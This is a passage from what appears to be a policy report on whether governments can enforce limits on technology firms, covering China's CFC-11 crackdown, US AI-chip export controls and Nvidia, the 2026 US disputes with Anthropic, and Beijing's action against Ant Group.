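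A more promising measure targeted carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, which only 16 plants in China produced as a by-product. Watching these large plants was far easier than searching for an unknown number of sheds. From June 2019 the ministry kept teams at all 16, in two-week shifts averaging about three people per plant, and ordered the owners to install meters that reported output continuously. The ministry also supplied the provinces with portable detectors, and ten chemical producers offered rewards of up to 500,000 yuan for reports of illegal activity.

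### The fall in emissions

Emissions still dropped sharply. Two papers in *Nature* in February 2021 measured the change, one of them for the whole world. The other, Park, Western, Saito and colleagues' *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021), used data from the stations in South Korea and Japan.

| Emissions of CFC-11, thousand tonnes a year | 2008–2012 | Peak years | 2019 |
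|---|---|---|---|
| World (Montzka and colleagues) | 56 | 69 (2014–2018) | 52 |
| Eastern China (Park and colleagues) | 7.2 | about 15 (2014–2017) | 5.0 |

Each year's global total is uncertain by about 10,000 tonnes, but much of that comes from uncertainty about how long the gas survives in the air, which affects every year alike, so the changes between years are known more precisely than the totals. Global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes from 2018 to 2019, give or take 6,000. Eastern China accounted for about 60% of the global decline between the 2014–2017 average and 2019, give or take 30 percentage points. The decline came before 2020, so the pandemic cannot explain it.

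Exposure may not have caused the whole decline. Park and colleagues also tracked carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12, which can both escape when a factory makes CFC-11. Emissions of both fell one to two years before CFC-11 emissions did, which suggests that CFC-11 production declined during 2017 and 2018. Some factories may therefore have stopped before the first *Nature* paper appeared in May 2018. Montzka and colleagues still think that enforcement after 2017, in China and elsewhere, was probably the cause.

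The return to the 2008–2012 level still fell slightly short of compliance, because emissions would have kept falling after 2010 without new production. Montzka and colleagues estimate that the world emitted 2,000 to 24,000 tonnes too much in 2019. Eastern China may also hold up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 in foam and other products than before the cheating began, and much of that will leak out over the coming decades.

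The global measurements end in mid-2020. In July 2021 EIA told the protocol's members that concentrations were falling again, though nobody knew the exact scale of the illegal emissions. China has kept tightening its rules since then, and in 2024 it substantially raised the penalties for offences involving ozone-depleting substances.

The Ozone Secretariat's *Information on illegal trade (production and consumption) reported by parties* lists four cases in 2020 in which Chinese authorities found illegal production of other ozone-depleting gases. Each case began with an industry whistle-blower and ended with a fine of 1 million yuan, far more than the fines per case in 2018. Since 2022, scientists have detected unexpected emissions of HFC-23, a greenhouse gas that the protocol also covers, and China is again under suspicion. Beijing began building its own monitoring stations in 2021, but Yang,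 writing in 2024, still considered long-term enforcement an unsolved problem.

### How far the case carries over to AI

China's central government failed for years to stop CFC-11 production in provinces close to the capital, even though it did not want the chemical produced. This looks like what Putnam called involuntary defection. The breach saved some foam makers money but did not benefit the leadership, which had a good record under the treaty and had taken foreign money to comply with it.

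The state then quickly placed officials inside every plant making a raw material for CFC-11, which few democracies could have done at such short notice. Within about 18 months of the first paper, emissions from eastern China had fallen below their earlier level. But Beijing acted only after foreigners had published the evidence, even though its own provincial officials had described the problem in print. A foreign government could reasonably conclude that Beijing can enforce a promise, but that outsiders may first have to draw its attention to violations.

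Outsiders would find it much harder to detect a broken promise in AI. CFC-11 drifts across borders, so scientists could measure it in South Korea and Japan without China's permission. A training run releases nothing comparable. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but not what its chips are computing. Even though outsiders could measure CFC-11, about five years passed between the first extra emissions and the first published warning.

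AI is easier to control than CFC-11, at least for now, because it has only a few frontier developers, all large and well known. They are more like the 50 licensed chemical companies than the foam makers, and Beijing showed with Ant Group and Didi that it can discipline such firms. Advanced chips might also be useful in the way carbon tetrachloride was, as an input that is easier to monitor than the finished product. If a small company could afford to train a dangerous model, the foam industry would be a better guide than Ant Group or Didi to what Beijing could prevent.

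Beijing's motives would also be different. China lost very little by giving up CFC-11, which had legal substitutes. An agreement to restrain advanced AI would require Chinese leaders to act against companies they want to succeed. Their speed in 2018 and 2019 is therefore evidence that they can act quickly, but much weaker evidence that they would choose to.

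## Nvidia and the US limits on selling AI chips to China

Since October 2022 the United States has barred its companies from selling their best AI chips to China without a licence. The main seller is Nvidia, a Californian company that dominates the market for processors that train and run AI models. The American government knew which company to watch and had clear legal power over it, whereas China's government had to search many small foam makers for CFC-11. Yet the United States repeatedly tightened and loosened the limits, and smugglers probably moved hundreds of thousands of restricted chips to China.

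The US limits on selling AI chips to China are a national policy, not a promise to a rival. But Washington has pressed Japan and the Netherlands, whose firms make much of the world's chipmaking machinery, to adopt matching controls, so both countries have had reason to wonder how long the US limits would last. Nvidia has weakened the limits by designing chips that just complied with them and by lobbying for looser rules, and third parties have weakened them by smuggling restricted chips into China.

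### How the performance line works

China cannot yet make many of the chips needed to train frontier models. *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (Feith, 2026) cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced computing capacity as the United States in 2026. American officials want to preserve that gap to make it harder for Chinese companies to build frontier models for either military or civilian use.

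The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricts chips based on figures on their specification sheets. Under its rules of 7 October 2022, a chip needed a licence if it had a computing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The computing score is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Link speed mattered because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another.

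Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so it needed a licence. In November 2022 Nvidia announced the A800, which had the same score but links of 400 gigabytes a second. A chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits, so the A800 did not need one. In March 2023 Nvidia did the same with its newer H100, which scores about 15,800, more than three times the limit. The Chinese version, the H800, had slower links but otherwise almost the same power for AI. The Chinese developer DeepSeek later reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

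On 17 October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test, so any data-centre chip scoring 4,800 or more now needed a licence. For weaker chips it added a density test, which divides the score by the chip's area in square millimetres, because a company could otherwise have sold several small, efficient chips in place of one big one. A data-centre chip needed a licence or advance notice if it scored at least 2,400 with a density of 1.6 or more, or at least 1,600 with a density of 3.2 or more.

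Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its score is 148 × 16 = 2,368, just under the limit of 2,400. Its area is 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of 2.9, just under the limit of 3.2. The H20 has about 85% less computing power than the H100, but its memory is faster. Memory speed often limits how quickly a chip can run a finished model, so the H20 was still useful for deploying AI on a large scale.

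| Chip | Computing score | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Memory speed (terabytes a second) | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | Licence needed from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | Free until October 2023 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 3.35 | Licence needed from October 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 3.35 | Free until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | Free until April 2025, then blocked, then licensed from mid-2025 |
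| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | 4.8 | Licensed case by case from January 2026 |

Nvidia broke no rule by designing these chips. When a limit is numerical, a company can design its next chip to fall just under it, and the government then needs months to write a new limit. In December 2023 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned that if a company redesigned a chip to get around the limit and it could still do AI, she would restrict its export the very next day. Her department had still not restricted exports of the H20 when she left office in January 2025. An agreement that banned training runs above a fixed amount of computation would probably have the same problem, since developers would learn to get more out of a run just below the limit.

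### From ban to sale

The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China on security grounds in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. The arrangement was odd because the government would earn money from a chip it had just blocked, and because American law forbids charging a fee for an export licence and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

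In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). BIS issued a rule in January that it would consider applications case by case. This time the chips passed through the United States before going to China, so the government could collect its share as a tariff. The H200's score is almost seven times that of the H20, which the same administration had blocked eight months earlier. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation newer, stayed off limits.

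Nvidia had lobbied hard. Days before the announcement, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met privately with Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee. Brown reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans* that one senator said he would not go to Huang for objective advice about selling to China. Nvidia also campaigned, with White House backing, to remove the GAIN AI Act from the annual defence bill. The act would have made chipmakers serve American buyers first. According to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Senator Jim Banks later told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the act.

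It is hard to tell how much this achieved. In a statement published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed to Huang's attendance at a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. But Huang attended one such dinner in April 2025, the same month the government blocked the H20, so access did not always get him what he wanted.

China's leaders also influenced US decisions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked renewed H20 sales to a deal over Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets, and the H200 decision followed Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in October 2025. The administration also shelved a rule that would have extended restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. Feith, a former National Security Council official, says it did so after Beijing threatened retaliation.

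### Beijing turns the chips away

Once the US allowed the sales, the Chinese government largely kept Chinese companies from buying. In summer 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, and officials discouraged firms from ordering it. No H200 had reached China by April 2026. By July, the US had licensed more buyers, but deliveries were still negligible, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026).

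In August the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200s, under import licences that Beijing granted case by case. Each had American permission for up to 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside the mainland, as James reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Nvidia still told investors to expect no data-centre revenue from China, but it then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in its third quarter.

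Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks Beijing would rather build demand for China's own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Feith suggests two other possible reasons. Some Chinese officials may have been holding out for Blackwells, or Chinese labs may already have been getting better chips by smuggling them or renting them abroad.

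This is fairly strong evidence that a party-state can hold back its private firms. ByteDance and Tencent apparently wanted the chips, but they waited months because Beijing would not let the chips in. Enforcement was easier because the buyers were few and large and the chips had to pass through customs, neither of which was true of CFC-11. Smuggled chips still kept arriving, so Beijing either could not stop them or did not much want to. Beijing was also protecting an industry it wanted to build up, and an AI agreement would not offer that benefit.

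### Smuggled chips

Independent analysts estimate that smugglers took the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s to China through 2025. The median, about 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power for AI. Even the lowest figure exceeds the 200,000 H200s that ByteDance and Tencent together had American permission to buy.

Prosecutors have brought some large cases. On 8 December 2025, the day Trump announced the H200 sales, the Justice Department said it had shut down a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. A Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty. In March 2026 a federal indictment accused a co-founder of Super Micro, a server maker and one of Nvidia's largest customers, of taking part in a $2.5 billion scheme. If prosecutors prove it, it would be the largest export-control case in American history.

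Commerce Department investigators began examining another Nvidia customer, the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed, in 2024. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) reports that the case later moved to the Justice Department and that no charges were public by 1 December 2026. It also cites a New York Times report, based on unnamed officials, that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025 and said a senior Commerce official had given permission. The department says it acted "strictly by the book". If the report is right, Nvidia had direct access to officials who were investigating one of its customers.

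Huang has denied that Nvidia sold restricted chips to China, according to ANI's *Nvidia Has Not Sold Restricted Chips to China* (2026). At a Senate hearing in December 2026, he acknowledged that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into the country.

The government has not pursued smugglers as hard as the estimates seem to justify. In June 2026 Feith told senators that Commerce was on course to add fewer names to its main export blacklist that year than in any year for a decade. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that the department had restricted seven Asian firms by late November.

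### The argument over sales

Supporters argue that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Developers write software for particular chips, and moving it to another maker's chips takes time and money. In Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*, Huang says that Huawei is flourishing in Nvidia's absence and now competes with American companies around the world. In July 2025, Lutnick similarly said he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology while the United States kept its best chips from them.

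Feith replies that selling China chips would not stop it from trying to build its own, since it came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles without comparable American export controls to provoke it. He thinks the controls are working. He says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Other critics blame Washington as much as Nvidia. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) accuse the government of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes for China to exploit".

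Beijing's reluctance to buy suggests that Chinese leaders also believe the sales create dependence. But a government that fears dependence can limit its firms' purchases to what its own industry cannot yet supply. The sales then give Chinese labs more computing power without tying them to Nvidia for long, which supports the critics' argument.

Huang's claim that China has all the chips it needs is also hard to believe. Leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have said publicly that limited access to advanced chips is their major constraint, and smugglers would be unlikely to take such risks to supply a market that already had enough.

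### The scandal of November 2026

Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after admitting to an affair with a business executive who had worked for Megaspeed and whom American authorities suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. Four days later BIS filed a rule that requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion. The rule also restricts chips for data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

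On 17 November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping H200s or similar chips to China, although the US government still allowed it to, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

Nvidia's board rejected Huang's offer to return, then reinstated him on 23 November after Trump stepped in. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump said (Huamani and Madhani 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). Nvidia acknowledged that its directors had relied on senior officials' assurances that Huang posed no security risk.

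Congress is close to writing some of the limits into law. Lawmakers put three chip measures into the defence bill in July, and Nvidia and its rival AMD were still lobbying the administration in September to remove or soften them, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the measures needed to stay in the bill.

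The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips abroad, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects Trump to sign the defence bill because he wants the military spending in it, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

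### A persuasive firm or a changeable government

At the hearing on 3 December, Warren said the main questions were how Huang had boosted Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security and "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The second question deserves at least as much attention as the first. BIS could have made its 2022 limits broader. It took a year to correct them, and the government took another 18 months to block the H20. Nobody has proved that Nvidia knowingly took part in smuggling.

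Nvidia's lobbying is the best evidence that it wore down the US government. Yet the company never won permission to sell Blackwell chips in China, and it was barred from selling the H20 there for three months under a president who liked its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Trump also got Nvidia's board to take Huang back, which he could hardly have done if the company controlled the government.

The government blocked the H20 and allowed it again within three months, under one president and with no election in between, so voters did not change the policy either. Because Congress had left such decisions to the executive, the limit lasted only as long as Trump believed in it, and Nvidia, Beijing and his own advisers could try to change his mind. In Putnam's terms, allowing sales of the H20 and H200 would be voluntary defection if the United States had promised another government that it would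 block them. The smuggling is closer to involuntary defection, although the government chose how much effort to put into stopping it.

A foreign partner might not care why the US limits weakened. The Netherlands and Japan restricted some of their own sales of chipmaking machines at Washington's request. Their companies' losses were the same whether Trump later approved the H200 because he listened to Huang or to Xi. The cause matters mainly for the remedy, since a statute would make it harder for a president to reverse the policy but would not by itself stop smugglers.

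The Dutch machine maker ASML expects about 20% of its revenue to come from China this year. If the MATCH Act passes, the Dutch government would have 150 days to align its controls with Washington's, while American law would guarantee the ban on Blackwell sales for only 18 months.

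## Washington's two disputes with Anthropic in 2026: what the US government can make a developer do

Nvidia's chips have to physically cross a border, but a frontier model usually stays on its developer's servers while customers use it over the internet. A government that wants to restrain the model therefore needs power over the developer. The US government used that power twice in 2026 on Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's two newest models offline for 18 days. In a separate dispute that began months earlier, the Pentagon shut Anthropic out of military work because the company would not let the armed forces use Claude for every lawful purpose.

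### Testing by agreement

Washington normally asks developers to cooperate. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models before release for national security risks such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. It does so under voluntary agreements with the major developers, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains. A developer that disliked CAISI's findings could presumably release its model anyway.

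On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a framework under which developers could let the government examine a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their ability to attack computer systems. Participation is voluntary, and this part of the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models, so it requires less of developers than some state laws do.

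Trump had refused to sign an earlier version on 21 May and cancelled a ceremony with technology executives, according to PBS, because he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

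At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Lutnick. It forbade the company to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times (2026). Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. Older Claude models stayed available.

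Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Officials also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too close to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

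Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the weakness was narrow and that other public models already had the capability it exposed. The company doubted that anyone could make safeguards perfect. It argued that if the government recalled every model with a flaw of this size, frontier developers would essentially have to stop releasing new ones. But Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process based on technical facts.

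Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the flaw. But it later named the rival and older models that had matched Fable's results in its tests, and outsiders could try most of them. The US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but that cooperation did not protect Anthropic from a sudden order three days after the launch.

Two weeks of daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what the company had done in the meantime. It had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases, though the filter also refused more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

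- to give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on them
- to tell officials quickly about serious ways around its safeguards and about patterns of misuse
- to provide staff and computing power for joint security research
- to work with the government and other companies on a voluntary standard for the industry.

Accounts differ on whether Mythos 5 was still restricted after 30 June. It was free of export controls, because Lutnick's announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, named both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. But Anthropic had never put Mythos on general sale. On 30 June it had restored access only for a set of American organisations and was still working with the government on access for its other partners. In September its successor, Mythos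 5.1, was still available only to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The legal ban had ended, so the remaining limits were Anthropic's own policy, which it coordinated with officials.

### A letter to one company

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which BIS's export-control rules provide for. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that BIS can use such a letter to tell a particular company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The bureau does not have to publish a rule first. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the Anthropic letter and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg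 Traurig, notes that the letter was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

The legal basis was doubtful. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Giving someone a model's trained parameters would probably count as a release, but someone who types a question into Fable sees only the answer, not the parameters or source code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

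Commerce could reply that rivals can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means sending it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic has often accused Chinese developers of doing this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay finds the argument weak, because the rules on deemed exports exclude the finished, machine-readable form of a program, even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. One of the provisions Lutnick cited also concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, while the letter covered foreigners from every country.

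A Biden administration rule could have given BIS a firmer basis for the letter by putting model parameters on the list of controlled items, but Trump's BIS rescinded it in May 2025. Legion Legaltech, a company, challenged the letter in court on 23 June 2026. The government withdrew the letter a week later, and so probably avoided a ruling on whether using a model counts as an export.

### The Pentagon rejects a developer's limits

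With Fable, the government wanted a restriction that Anthropic thought unnecessary, whereas the Pentagon wanted the company to give up restrictions it thought essential. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute developed.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for them had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that kill without human control. The Pentagon nevertheless gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude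 was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. The company refused. On the day of the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving some up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and that no military contractor could do any business with it. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Hegseth's under secretary was still exchanging contract drafts with Amodei and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

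A supply-chain-risk designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier that might allow someone to sabotage or spy on its systems. Congress created one version in 2010 because it feared that foreign-made parts would leave military networks open to attack. The Pentagon used both that version and one from a 2018 law against Anthropic. Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, which reached opposite conclusions on largely the same events. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the second ruling.

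| | California district court, 27 August | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Act of 2010 | Act of 2018 |
| Was there a security risk? | No more than with any other AI model | Yes, the Pentagon had "ample support" for its view |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term that the Pentagon thought essential |
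| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |
| Outcome | Designation unlawful, as was the ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic | Designation lawful, by two votes to one |

The August victory did not restore Anthropic's military business. Within days the government told the appeals court that the two designations were distinct, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

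The two courts differed partly over how a supplier might cause harm. The California court concentrated on models already in use. It found that Anthropic could not see, change or shut down a model once the military had it, and that it had no technical means of enforcing its two limits, which were only contract terms. The appeals court gave more weight to the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the appeals court's opinion, had pointed out at the May hearing that the military would soon need newer models and that AI was changing every few months (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)). Judge Karen Henderson, who called the Pentagon's action "a spectacular overreach" at the same hearing, later dissented.

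The Pentagon has a reasonable concern. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business but should not keep control over lawful military uses of a vital system (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). Few armies would want a supplier to decide how they can use their equipment in a war. But the Pentagon could have met that concern by buying from someone else, as the California court said it was free to do, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. The designation went further by also keeping contractors from using Claude in their military work.

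If the appeals ruling stands, a developer's own restraint can count as a security risk. Every developer trains some limits into its models and can add more to the next version. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves all contractors less certain of their position.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because the full court has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

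### The threat to compel

At the February meeting, Hegseth also raised the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. He warned he might use it to declare Anthropic essential to national security and make it supply Claude without its restrictions. The California court remarked that this was hard to reconcile with his other threat, to exclude the company as a danger.

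Hegseth chose to exclude Anthropic rather than invoke the Defense Production Act, so nobody yet knows how far the act applies to AI. An order to supply an existing model to the military would probably be easier to defend than an order to train a new one without certain limits. The act would also be a poor basis for an international agreement on restraint, since Congress designed it mainly to make companies produce things. But it might help the government learn what companies are doing, since President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used it to require companies to report.

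### Stopping one developer, binding them all

The Fable order shows that the US government can take a leading model away from hundreds of millions of people in an evening. The government needed no new law, and the company obeyed before any judge had considered the order. A foreign government that doubted Washington could control its AI companies at all would have to reconsider.

But the letter restricted only foreigners' use of the models, and Americans lost access because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. The letter also did not stop Anthropic from training a more powerful model, which is what an agreement with China would most likely have to prevent. Export-control law can do little to prevent such training, because a training run inside the United States exports nothing unless foreigners gain access to the technology.

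An "is informed" letter also works only on a company the government already knows about. A general rule would have to define the forbidden activity in advance and apply to developers that officials had never heard of. The executive order of 2 June disclaimed any such rule for new models. But in January 2026 Hegseth had ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services must allow "any lawful use", so the government's only general requirement in these disputes stopped contractors from prohibiting lawful uses of their AI.

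Pressure on one developer can still change how others behave. On the day Lutnick partly released Mythos 5, OpenAI gave its new GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners that the government had approved. Semafor interpreted this as the start of a system in which Washington controls the release of frontier models, which officials were building "on the fly". Because there are so few frontier developers, such informal control might restrain nearly all of them. But Washington would find it hard to offer this control as a commitment, because a foreign government could not read its terms or tell when officials had stopped insisting on them. European officials were already frustrated that access to the best models now depended on decisions in Washington.

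The Pentagon dispute also shows a limit to this kind of pressure. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts. The government could punish the company for its two restrictions, but Anthropic still kept them.

### Courts, elections and the value of a promise

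Anyone negotiating with the United States has to consider that a judge may cancel what the president has promised. The California court threw out a designation that the president and the secretary of war had publicly supported. If an AI agreement rested on letters like Lutnick's, a company that lost money could argue that using a model is not an export, and it might well win.

Even so, the two rulings suggest that courts are less of a threat to a promise of restraint than they first appear. The Pentagon lost in California largely because it gave Anthropic no hearing beforehand, skipped steps that the statute required and publicly attacked the company's opinions. A law that applied the same technical limits to every developer, and let them contest decisions, would avoid most of these faults. The appeals court was reluctant to second-guess the executive on national security. When it refused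 in April to suspend the designation, it found that the military's needs during an active conflict outweighed the financial harm to one company. A president who presented an AI agreement as a matter of national security could hope for similar deference, though probably less of it in peacetime.

The Pentagon case also supports the view that open courts give foreign governments warning of trouble. It made public two documents that few governments would release voluntarily. The first is a four-page document in which the Pentagon's under secretary set out its internal reasons for acting against Anthropic, and the second is a friendly email he sent two days later.

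The June letter came with no such warning. It was secret until Bloomberg published it on 16 June, and the government ended the restriction itself. Courts can more easily free a company from an order than make the government keep one in place. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should normally presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. If Lutnick had promised Beijing that Fable would stay offline and then changed his mind, an American court probably would not have stopped him.

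Elections add to the risk, because a new president can revoke a predecessor's executive order on their first day in office. As with the chip limits, a statute would be harder to abandon than anything the government used against Anthropic. But Congress would have to pass it, and a president who balked at a voluntary testing scheme in May seems unlikely to ask for a compulsory one.

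## Ant Group and Didi: how Beijing disciplines private technology firms

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and sued it in two courts. By contrast, China's biggest technology companies complied when Beijing cracked down on them between 2020 and 2023, calling off a share sale, paying very large fines and reorganising themselves. These cases involve payments, online shopping and taxis rather than AI, but they are good evidence of how much power the party-state has over private firms and how consistently it uses that power.

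### The listing that Ant called off

Ant Group runs Alipay, the world's largest digital payments platform. It also arranged loans that partner banks mostly funded. In the autumn of 2020 it was about to sell $35 billion of shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong, in what would have been the largest stock-market listing ever. In late October its co-founder Jack Ma, who also co-founded the online retailer Alibaba, gave a speech criticising China's financial regulators as too cautious.

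On 2 November the central bank and three other regulators called Ma to a joint meeting, which Fortune (2020) described as rare. Officials use such meetings to tell executives what they dislike and what they expect to change. A summons is not a penalty, and officials can issue one without proving an offence. At about the same time, regulators published draft rules for online lenders. According to BOFIT's *Weekly Review 46/2020* (2020), these would have limited the size of loans and made platforms fund much more of the lending themselves, which threatened the most profitable part of Ant's business.

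The Shanghai Stock Exchange stopped the listing the next day, two days before trading was due to start. Its *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) cites two listing rules and concludes that Ant "may no longer meet" the conditions for listing because regulators had summoned its leaders and the regulatory environment had changed. Regulators had created both grounds within the previous few days.

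The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Q&A on the Suspension of IPO by Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2021) later described the suspension as a decision by Ant and its underwriters that the exchange "respects and supports".

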